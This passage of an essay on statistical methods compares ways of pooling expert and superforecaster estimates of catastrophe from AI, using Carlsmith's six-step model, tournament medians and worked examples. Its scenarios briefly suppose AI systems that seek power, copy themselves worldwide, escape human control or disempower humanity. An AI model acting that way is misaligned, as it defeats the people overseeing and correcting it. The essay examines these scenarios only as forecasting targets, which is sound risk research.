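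Sevilla mostly accepted the geometric mean of odds, citing its forecasting record. To the complaint that a single answer of 0% would make the whole estimate zero, Sevilla replied that the arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because if one person in ten is sure of catastrophe, the average is at least 10% whatever the others think. Anyone worried about outliers could move them to the 5th and 95th percentiles. Sevilla thought Bates should have calculated each forecaster's overall probability first and then pooled the results, but also doubted that a survey of this kind was strong evidence.

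Zach Stein-Perlman thought the problem was the choice of average and that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean, 9.7%. A commenter on the original essay had argued for this with a bet on two coins. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The bet pays $80 if both coins land heads and costs $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would make the same bet appear to lose $11 on average. Bates replied that there might be no principled reason to prefer either average for the survey, and that the spread of results mattered more.

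Sevilla's change alone raises the headline estimate from 1.6% to 2.3%, a figure Bates had already reported in 2022. Stein-Perlman's alone raises it to 9.7%, but this is still the product of the step means, so it keeps the mixing that Sevilla and Sanders objected to. Making both changes gives 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own 15%. The mixing makes little difference under the geometric mean of odds but a large one under the arithmetic mean, which may be why the argument about averages took up so much of the original discussion.

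The survey also asked people for their overall estimate. Bates reported that the pooled answer roughly matched the product of the pooled steps, 18.7%, and took this as a sign that respondents were consistent. But multiplying each respondent's own step answers and pooling the products with the same average gives only 2.3%. If the overall question covered the same route to catastrophe, many respondents must have stated a total far above what their six answers imply. Pooling each forecaster's total, as Sevilla recommended, could therefore give about 2% or nearly 20%, depending on whether the analyst calculates the totals or asks for them.

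## How superforecaster panels and tournaments combined their answers

Several organisations have paid skilled forecasters to estimate AI risk more carefully than people do in an open survey. Some asked for the probability of each step, others asked for the overall probability, and the company Good Judgment asked the same forecasters for both. Most of these forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI.

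### One panel, asked twice

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, under which superforecasters would review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probabilities of its six steps. Twenty-one of them answered on their own in September 2022, each giving six step probabilities and an overall probability. Good Judgment listed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their numbers, and some other superforecasters joined. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answer to each question.

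| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall answer | 0.3% | 1% |

In May 2023 the panel's median overall answer was about five times the product of its median step probabilities. Eight months earlier, the product was about three times the median overall answer. During the discussion, the panel's estimate fell by three-quarters if measured by that product, but more than tripled if measured by the median overall answer.

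Carlsmith published each forecaster's September answers, so we can calculate that round in both orders. Twenty of the forecasters gave a number for every step.

| Average | Step-first | Person-first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.14% |

One forecaster's answer for disempowerment appears as 0%, and a few people gave 100% for other steps. Using the geometric mean of odds would therefore require changing some answers first, as Bates did.

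With arithmetic means, person-first pooling gives a higher figure than step-first pooling, as it did for Carlsmith's original reviewers. But here the higher figure depends on two people, whose answers multiply to 16% and 7.8% and make up 80% of the sum. Without them, person-first pooling gives the lower mean, 0.32% compared with 0.54%. Many of the remaining 18 gave a low answer to one late step and a high answer to another. One put high-impact failures at 2% and disempowerment at 50%, while another put them at 60% and 1%. Step-first pooling combines the 60% from one with the 50% from the other, which produces a risk that neither person's answers imply.

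Eighteen of the September forecasters stated their total as a single number, and for 13 of them it roughly matched the product of their steps. One of the exceptions gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three steps and a total of 5%. That person's six answers multiply to 0.007%, about 1/700 of the stated total. Perhaps this forecaster answered the later questions with something close to the overall risk, forgetting that each question assumed the earlier steps had happened. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the last three steps and a total of 15%, but the product of all six steps was 0.4%. A third mismatch arose only because Carlsmith averaged two sets of answers that the forecaster had given under different definitions.

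Among the 18, these mismatches hardly affect the median, which is 0.20% for the products and 0.25% for the stated totals. The mean is more sensitive to them, at 1.6% and 2.6%.

Unlike the survey for the original reviewers, this one ended with a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents were asked whether multiplying their six answers gave a significantly different result from estimating the same risk directly, and in which direction. This is a good check for bias from a long chain of steps in one person's estimate, but it can't detect covariance across forecasters.

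We can't determine from the medians alone how much of the five-fold gap in May 2023 comes from covariance. The covariance formula doesn't apply to medians, and the median steps needn't multiply to the median total even if every forecaster is consistent. Some forecasters may also have given totals that didn't match the product of their own steps, as a few had in September. And if some of the people who joined later skipped a question, the medians come from slightly different groups.

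The gap depends heavily on the last two steps. If their medians had stayed at the September values of 13.5% and 76.5%, the May product would have been 1.1%, close to the stated 1%. The median for the catastrophe step was particularly unstable. In September, seven people put this step at 20% or lower, 13 put it at 50% or higher, and nobody was in between, so a few changes of mind or new panelists could move the median a long way. Carlsmith was also less inclined to defer to forecasters on this step, because he thought whether a world run by power-seeking AI would be a catastrophe was largely a philosophical question.

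Good Judgment's panel also answered supplementary questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly anything a person can. The median forecaster gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. People could confuse this figure with the earlier ones, but the question was different. The figure is higher than 1% partly because the question assumes AGI exists, allows another 130 years, and covers any route to disaster, not only Carlsmith's six steps.

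The panel's median for AGI by 2070 was 40%. Multiplying that by 6% gives 2.4%, but this figure also comes from taking the median for each step before multiplying, and it still has the later deadline. The 40% doesn't contradict the panel's 80% for Carlsmith's first step, because that step sets a different threshold, though Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions justified so large a gap.

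### Panels that asked only for totals

If a panel gives only total probabilities, the analyst can't pool steps in the wrong order, but still has to choose which kind of average to use and whose answers to include.

Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruited most of its members for their strong records on public forecasting platforms, pooled its members' estimates in September 2022. The group had discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings, but its survey didn't ask for a probability for each of the six steps. Eleven members gave their probability that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happened before APS systems arrived. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The writer who compiled them dropped the highest and the lowest, took the geometric mean of odds of the other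 nine, and got 25%.

Dropping the extremes had little effect; including them would raise the figure only to about 27%. The choice of people mattered more. Before joining the group, five of the eleven had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Their aggregate was 14%.

The group also gave a 73% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying these gives about 28%, which is close to the 25% mostly by luck, because the 38% is conditional on an earlier arrival date, has no deadline for the catastrophe and includes catastrophes other than a takeover.

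The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. Participants gave total probabilities, and the institute reported each group's median. Hadshar summarises the AI results.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
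|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Consistent forecasters give at least as high a probability of catastrophe by 2100 as by 2050, so their median is also at least as high. But medians don't necessarily preserve the ratios and sums in individual forecasts. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction (0.38%) by their median for catastrophe (2.13%) suggests an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, but possibly no one on the panel believed that.

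The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 also don't add up. Those for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters total about 0.47%, but the median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Causes missing from the list may explain part of the difference. The rest could come from using medians, which may not add up even if each forecaster's own numbers do. Arithmetic means of the same people's answers would add up exactly, provided the causes didn't overlap and included every possible cause.

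A mean would have been far more sensitive than the median to a few high answers. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the risk of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer contributes 0.25 percentage points to the mean, which is 2,500 times the final median of 0.0001%.

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer. The five AI experts who did this best, the top fifth, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Counting only these five would cut the experts' estimate more than tenfold, while switching the order of pooling for Carlsmith's reviewers never changed an average by more than a factor of about three and a half. It isn't known whether people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate over 80 years. The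 superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 kept its two groups' forecasts separate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The participants read, debated and revised their forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

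The study reported these medians side by side. Pooling the final two medians would give 10% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, and a reader would learn little about either group from either figure. The groups' medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human wellbeing within a thousand years.

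### Conditional forecasts

These projects also collected some conditional forecasts, which bring back the choice of order.

The 2022 tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but a later survey did. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Multiplying 13% by 1% gives 0.13%, which leaves roughly 0.1 percentage points of the 0.225% for worlds without AGI by 2070. One person could consistently hold all these views, since AGI might still arrive between 2070 and 2100.

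The AI experts' medians were 2% overall and 6% given AGI by 2070. Anyone who held both views would have to think AGI by 2070 was at most one-third likely. The numbers are hard to compare precisely, because the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, and 23 experts answered the conditional question while the 2% comes from 21. Hadshar gives only medians, not the totals that each person's answers imply.

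In the study of sceptics and concerned experts, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most. For example, a sceptic who put the risk at 1% might give a crux a 20% chance of happening, and expect to move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, those two forecasts average to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues kept each person's answers together and calculated how much each crux would be expected to narrow the disagreement between pairs of participants. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. For the median pair, it would be expected to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

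The researchers didn't ask participants how the cruxes were related to one another, and listed this as a problem for future work. For example, if evaluators find that AI systems seek power, other warning signs are probably more likely. Without the conditional probabilities between cruxes, nobody can link several of them into a chain, even for a single participant.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about early signs of AI-caused extinction and turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated the most promising questions, and 11 concerned experts rated some of them. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered four events in combination: AI systems cutting many people off from things like money or voting, pathogens that could cause extinction becoming feasible, AI killing over a million people without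 an effective response, and developers shutting down an expensive AI system because it sought power.

Four events that may or may not happen make 16 possible scenarios. Each superforecaster gave every scenario a probability, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 within each one. The form multiplied each pair of answers, added the results and showed the person the total risk their answers implied. The researchers therefore had a consistent total for each person, but to draw the group's tree they averaged the scenario probabilities and the extinction probabilities separately. This method, step-first pooling, gave a total risk of 0.94%.

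Pooling the same people's own totals would probably have given a lower figure. In July 2023, the eight superforecasters' totals averaged about 0.25%, or roughly 2 percentage points in sum. By the time of the combinations survey, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, another had gone from 1% to 4.2%, five had not changed their totals, and the eighth didn't take part. The seven totals therefore added up to at most about 5.6 points, an average of no more than 0.8%.

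Here, step-first pooling seems to have raised the estimate. One superforecaster's answers from the earlier survey show how this can happen. This person saw only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would cut people off from money or voting by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, and would mostly change their forecasts only a little.

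The outlier gave the event a probability of 0.5% and extinction given the event a probability of 10%. Their probability of both is therefore 0.05%, which adds about 0.006 percentage points to an average across eight people. If an analyst instead averages each column separately and multiplies the results, the outlier's 10% adds 1.25 points to the average risk given the event. Multiplied by the average probability of the event, about 16%, this adds 0.2 points to the total, which is about 30 times as much as before and close to the group's entire estimate of 0.25%.

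No one person could consistently hold all the published averages for this event. On average, the superforecasters would multiply their risk estimate by 13.4 if it happened. That would raise the probability of extinction from 0.25% to 3.35%. Multiplying 3.35% by the event's 16% probability gives a 0.54% chance of both the event and extinction, more than double the 0.25% chance of extinction. Each participant's answers were checked for this mistake, and those who made it were asked to revise, but checking individual answers can't prevent it from reappearing in the averages.

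To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues first calculated how much information each person would expect to get from a question, then averaged these scores. They note in a footnote that, because of this order, the probabilities in their diagram of the experts' views do not reproduce the average scores. Each expert had seen only a few of the questions, so the diagram multiplies the whole group's average risk of 17% by the average change for each question.

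### Panels and risk models since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the largest recent panel, a group of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI each month. In the first results, the median forecasts for 2030 were that AI would use 7% of US electricity, assist with 18% of work hours and give daily companionship to 15% of adults. The experts forecast each quantity separately and don't estimate a chain of steps, so the order of pooling doesn't matter. The median expert may be a different person for each question, so the three medians together may not match any one expert's view of 2030.

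The panel includes 60 superforecasters and has forecast when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel can also repeat questions, as it did in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which returned to a question from summer 2025. When the same people answer twice, analysts can measure how each person's forecast changed instead of comparing the medians of two different groups.

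The wording of a question can change what the average answer means. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error in the original report over a question framed as a prediction of people's judgments. The institute corrected the error. The average answer to such a question estimates what people will say, so using it as a pooled probability of the event would be a mistake.

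MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that 18 of these had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But each risk would also average 10% if half the experts gave 20% to every risk and half gave 0%. Even if each expert thought the risks were independent, their own chances of at least one catastrophe would then be 98% and 0%, which average 49%. When experts' probabilities have positive covariance, averaging them for each risk before combining the risks overstates the chance that at least one thing goes wrong, but understates the chance that everything in a chain does.

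The clearest published case of person-first pooling is a December 2025 cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence for each factor at five levels of AI ability. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and estimated everything again.

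Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and takes every factor from that expert. Murray and colleagues chose this method because they expected an expert's estimates to be correlated. Their methodology paper is less specific, describing aggregation "across experts and risk factors", which could mean either order.

The order of averaging and multiplying can matter even more in models of this type than in a chain of probabilities, because numbers of attackers and dollars of damage have no upper limit. The nine experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the probabilities. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year costing $1 million each, and another expects 1,000 costing $10 million each. Their totals are $100 million and $10 billion, which average about $5 billion. Averaging each factor first gives 550 attacks at $5.5 million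 each, or about $3 billion.

However, keeping each expert's answers together may not capture all the relevant correlation. The model links the factors through the AI system's benchmark score, but once that score is fixed, it appears to draw one expert's values for the different factors independently. An expert may be unsure about something that affects several factors at once, such as how competent the defenders are. If the expert thinks two steps each have a 90% chance of success in one case and a 10% chance in the other, depending on the defenders, and considers the two cases equally likely, the probability that both steps succeed is 41%. Drawing the two values separately gives an average of 25%. These are the same numbers as in the example of two disagreeing forecasters, but here they come from one person's uncertainty.

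The wording of the conditions is a smaller worry. Experts in the study estimated the probability of each step given that the previous step had succeeded, while Carlsmith's questionnaire listed every earlier step. The two wordings are equivalent if experts understand that an attack can reach the previous step only by succeeding at every step before it. An expert who missed this might underestimate the probabilities of later steps.

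The human experts worked on only one of the nine attack scenarios, so Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different cybersecurity experts to cover the rest. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these differences were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. The human results were also so skewed that the mean was above the range containing the middle half of the simulation's outcomes, which means the expected damage was quite different from a typical outcome.

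SaferAI asked experts about each step, although its calculation uses each expert's total in the end. One of the modellers argued in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that explicit steps show where experts disagree and why. For example, some experts objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to estimate from it, a problem that a bare total would have hidden. This is a good reason to ask about steps, but it doesn't require pooling the estimates step by step.

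*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, also builds a risk estimate from expert judgments. It reports that median total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A "median total" can mean either the median of the experts' own totals or the median result of a simulation that mixes their answers. The two could differ greatly when a small group of experts disagrees about several factors.

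## What an average across worldviews means

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the two highest totals among the nine reviewers who answered all six of Carlsmith's questions. In 2025 both helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve very fast. Someone who expects this has reason to give several steps high probabilities, because powerful systems would arrive soon and people would have little time to notice and correct a failure. A worldview is a set of connected beliefs like these, which shapes a forecaster's answers to several steps at once.

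If worldviews cause much of the covariance between steps, averaging across forecasters means averaging across rival theories of how AI works, and it isn't obvious what the result describes.

### How closely the answers hang together

Unlike *AI 2027*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and predictions. They warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also think that if their worldview is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

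*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some survey evidence for such bundles. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Some of the statements resemble steps, although the answers are levels of agreement rather than probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.9 for "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and academics averaged 3.2. For the idea that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the averages were 1.3 and 2.9. Safety researchers would therefore probably give higher probabilities than academics for the steps on both timelines and disempowerment.

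The clusters are loose, however. Field's diagram of them links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, and shows only the statements with the strongest correlations. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their own arguments about the economy and about safety overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. A forecaster can evidently be right about some steps and wrong about others, since they report that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology proved "eerily accurate", while his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction.

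### Averages that describe neither world

Suppose a panel has two members. One thinks AI is progressing slowly and people can correct its failures, and the other thinks it is progressing quickly and people can't. Both members answer the same three questions, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Slow view | Fast view | Plain average | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
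| Advanced AI arrives within ten years | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| It causes a serious failure | 50% | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| People never regain control | 2% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| All three | 0.2% | 64.8% | 16.1% | 32.5% |

The plain averages describe AI that arrives at a moderate speed and has about an even chance of escaping control after a serious failure. That could happen, but neither forecaster believes it will or has given any reason to expect it.

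Another problem with the 46% is that the two forecasters may have different situations in mind. If both are told that advanced AI has arrived and caused a serious failure, the one with the slow view might imagine a system a little better than today's that has crashed a payment network, which takes engineers a few months to repair. The one with the fast view might imagine a system that has improved itself many times and copied itself around the world. In that case, the 2% is an estimate for the first situation and the 90% is an estimate for the second, so their average isn't an answer to any single question.

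The same difficulty arose when the two real camps tried to find out where they agreed. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors, says that different uses of the term "strong AGI" have caused substantial confusion. The essay defines it as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build this alone, because they think it would take a long period of feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* authors expect it to follow quickly once AI automates AI research. If a survey asked both camps what would happen "given strong AGI", they would be picturing very different paths to it.

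Once the essay specified that people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the camps agreed that the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor said that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. More detailed conditions can therefore bring conditional forecasts closer together, shifting the disagreement to how likely the condition is.

The reweighted 79% in the table is the probability that someone who gives the two views equal credence should hold after learning that the first two steps have happened.

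### If exactly one worldview is right

Person-first pooling has a simple interpretation here. If exactly one of the two worldviews is right, then

P(catastrophe) = P(slow view is right) × 0.2% + P(fast view is right) × 64.8%.

With equal credence in each, this gives 32.5%, the average of the two totals. An average of this kind is called a mixture.

Tammet and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. A claim is 30% likely to be true of one and 80% likely to be true of the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, because each reading must be weighted by its probability. By the same logic, an analyst who weights all forecasters equally is treating their worldviews as equally likely to be right, knowingly or not.

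The conditions for averaging are quite strict. According to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, it makes sense if one expert's probabilities are well calibrated and already use all the available information, the others add nothing useful, and you can't tell which expert is the good one even after seeing the answers. Averaging is wrong if the experts have separate evidence about the same case.

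People who discuss forecasting online often recommend the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for all-things-considered views, in which each forecaster has already allowed for the possibility that other people are right. Panels on AI risk rarely report which kind of answer they collected.

If the two invented forecasters hedge, each giving 80% credence to their own worldview and 20% to the other, their totals become 13.1% and 51.9%.

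| Method | Each answers from their own worldview | Each gives the other worldview 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of totals | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds of totals | 5.7% | 28.7% |
| Step averages, multiplied | 16.1% | 28.7% |

The two figures of 28.7% match by coincidence. The arithmetic mean of the totals doesn't change, because the forecasters hedge equally. If only the worried one hedged, the mean would fall to 26.0%, which in effect gives the other more influence for not hedging. The results of the other two methods depend heavily on how much the forecasters hedge, and both move most of the way towards 32.5% when they do.

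Hedging also changes the step probabilities in a way many forecasters may not expect. A sceptic who gives the fast view 20% credence at the start should give it 64% if the first two steps happen, since those steps are much more likely on the fast view. The sceptic's answer to the last question should therefore be 59%, not 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to reason this way. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design. A very low probability for a late step may mean that the forecaster assumed one worldview without considering what the earlier steps would imply about it.

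So the choice of average matters most when forecasters haven't hedged, which is also when the usual advice favours the arithmetic mean. But a wide gap between totals doesn't prove that people failed to hedge. The sceptical and concerned groups debated AI risk with each other for eight weeks in 2023, and their medians still ended more than a hundredfold apart.

### Objections to the mixture

The formula's obvious weakness is that it assumes one of the worldviews is right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe at least three in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Some people expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI soon, and some think it will take new methods. Others doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly, and people in this group can hold almost any view about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues present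 these worldviews as ideal types and note that many experts hold hybrid views.

If a reader gives 30% credence to "none of the above" and splits the rest equally between the slow and fast views, the probability of catastrophe could be from 23% to 53%, depending on the risk in the unlisted worlds. Leaving those worlds out amounts to assuming that their average risk is 32.5%, the same as the average of the slow and fast views.

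An argument about betting shows when in-between worlds matter. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992) imagine a coin with independent tosses and a chance of heads somewhere from 10% to 50%. Two heads in a row can stand for a two-step risk chain. An expert who says 10% puts the chance of two heads at 1%, and one who says 50% puts it at 25%. Person-first averaging gives 13%, while step-first pooling gives 30% × 30%, or 9%.

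Both experts consider the tosses independent, but in the averaged forecast they are dependent. Kyburg and Pittarelli show that a gambler can exploit someone who bets according to that forecast. Such a bettor would pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and would charge $25.50 for a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the coin's true chance of heads is 30%, that person loses an average of $10 per pair of tosses.

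The average loses money over the long run, though not on every pair, and only if the true chance lies between the two experts' figures. It breaks even if the true chance is exactly 10% or exactly 50%, as the mixture assumes. Someone who considers every value from 10% to 50% equally likely should put the chance of two heads at 10.3%, which is between the two pooled figures. For AI risk, the person-first figure will similarly be too high if moderate worldviews that nobody on the panel holds are quite likely.

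The weights are a more serious problem in practice, because they depend on whom the organisers invited. Field sent most of the invitations to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers. Suppose, to exaggerate, that all the safety researchers held the fast view above and everyone else held the slow one. Weighting each person equally would then give a risk of 6%. A panel with equal numbers from each group would give 32.5%, although nobody's opinion would have changed. Weighting people equally also counts one argument ten times if ten of them learned it from the same report.

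Equal weights are hard to justify, but so are most of the alternatives, because there is no good track record to base them on. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each kind of expertise deserves.

Some people also object that the most worried forecasters dominate the mean, as Bjorn did when his estimate was averaged with Aida's. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the tickets look like an excellent investment.

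A reply in the same discussion uses similar numbers for a different question, whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out how unlikely it is that a random virus contains the sequence. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the outlier is right, but the numbers alone don't distinguish this case from the lottery, so an analyst has to look at the reasons behind the high estimate.

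As with Bjorn, this dominance isn't a flaw if the analyst has given the worried forecasters' worldview a fair weight. Sceptics who find 32.5% absurd should argue for giving the fast view less weight, because lowering their own estimate further would barely change the average.

Finally, neither forecaster believes the 32.5%, and a panel has no beliefs of its own. An example from Kyburg and Pittarelli shows when this matters. A die is biased so that either 1 or 2 comes up a quarter of the time and the other a twelfth of the time, but we don't know which is which. The average for each is one-sixth, as if the die were fair. That is the right probability for a single bet on the first roll, but it would be wrong to keep using it for a long series of rolls, because the results would soon show which number the die favours.

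An AI catastrophe resembles a single roll of a die in that it could happen only once. But governments will make many decisions about AI before any catastrophe, and evidence about which worldview is right will keep arriving. A pooled figure can therefore be a reasonable basis for today's choice even if it poorly describes what people should expect to learn.

### Forecasts as evidence

Someone who has to act could treat the panel's answers as evidence, like readings from instruments of unknown quality. Statisticians sometimes call this the supra-Bayesian approach. The decision-maker starts with their own probability and updates it on the reports:

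P(catastrophe | reports) ∝ P(catastrophe) × P(reports | catastrophe).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The decision-maker does the same calculation for no catastrophe, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 100%.

Combining what forecasters know can give a probability far from any average of their forecasts. Suppose a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to Ann, Ben and Cara, one card each, and the king wins. Ann and Ben each look at their own card and say Cara has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the king, so Cara must have it. Her chance of winning is therefore 100%, while any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

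The method can also use information that pooling leaves out. In another of Kyburg and Pittarelli's examples, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The professors give similar probabilities for New Jersey, 85% and 90%, but the second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The man would be wise to trust the first professor more, which he couldn't tell from the New Jersey answers alone. Kyburg and Pittarelli credit the statistician Dennis Lindley with the general point that people's full sets of answers contain more information than their answers to individual questions. Similarly, a forecaster's full set of answers may show that they misread a step, as seems to have happened with one of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers.

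P(reports | catastrophe) is hard to estimate. Suppose a minister starts at 10% and hears a respected expert say 65%. The minister thinks such an expert would say this 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, because some experts are worried either way. The minister should move only to 14%. If the 60% were instead 10%, the minister should move to 50%. Nobody has data on how often experts give such high estimates in worlds that turn out to be safe. This approach is the most principled, but it replaces arbitrary weights with guesses that may be equally arbitrary, and two ministers could read the same panel and reach very different conclusions.

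### Keeping the disagreement in the answer

Another approach is to leave the probabilities unpooled and work with the whole set, but the set may not determine which action to take. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and a government has three options. It can pass no new rules, require safeguards that halve the risk but add a loss of 5, or impose a moratorium that removes nine-tenths of the risk but adds a loss of 20. The table gives the expected loss from each option.

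| Option | Slow view | Fast view | Equal mixture | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0.2 | 64.8 | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| Safeguards | 5.1 | 37.4 | 21.3 | 10.9 |
| Moratorium | 20.0 | 26.5 | 23.3 | 19.8 |

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one probability in the set, and that the set should include every mixture of the members' views. All three options are then permissible, so the rule doesn't help the government choose. Kyburg and Pittarelli argue that adding the mixtures can cause needless indecision. Without them, only the two extremes are permissible here, because safeguards are not best under either view. This narrows the choice but excludes safeguards, which most people would probably see as the sensible compromise.

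A rule from the statistician Leonard Savage does better in this case. Each member's regret for an option is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the member's favourite option. The group picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is safeguards. The rule requires no weights, but it gives the most extreme members a lot of influence, so the choice of panel members still matters.

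If the decision is based on a single pooled figure, safeguards are the best choice for any risk between 10% and 37.5%. The step-first and person-first figures of 16.1% and 32.5% both fall in this range, so the order of pooling wouldn't affect the decision. The 6% from a panel with few safety researchers falls below the range, so the best choice would then be no new rules.

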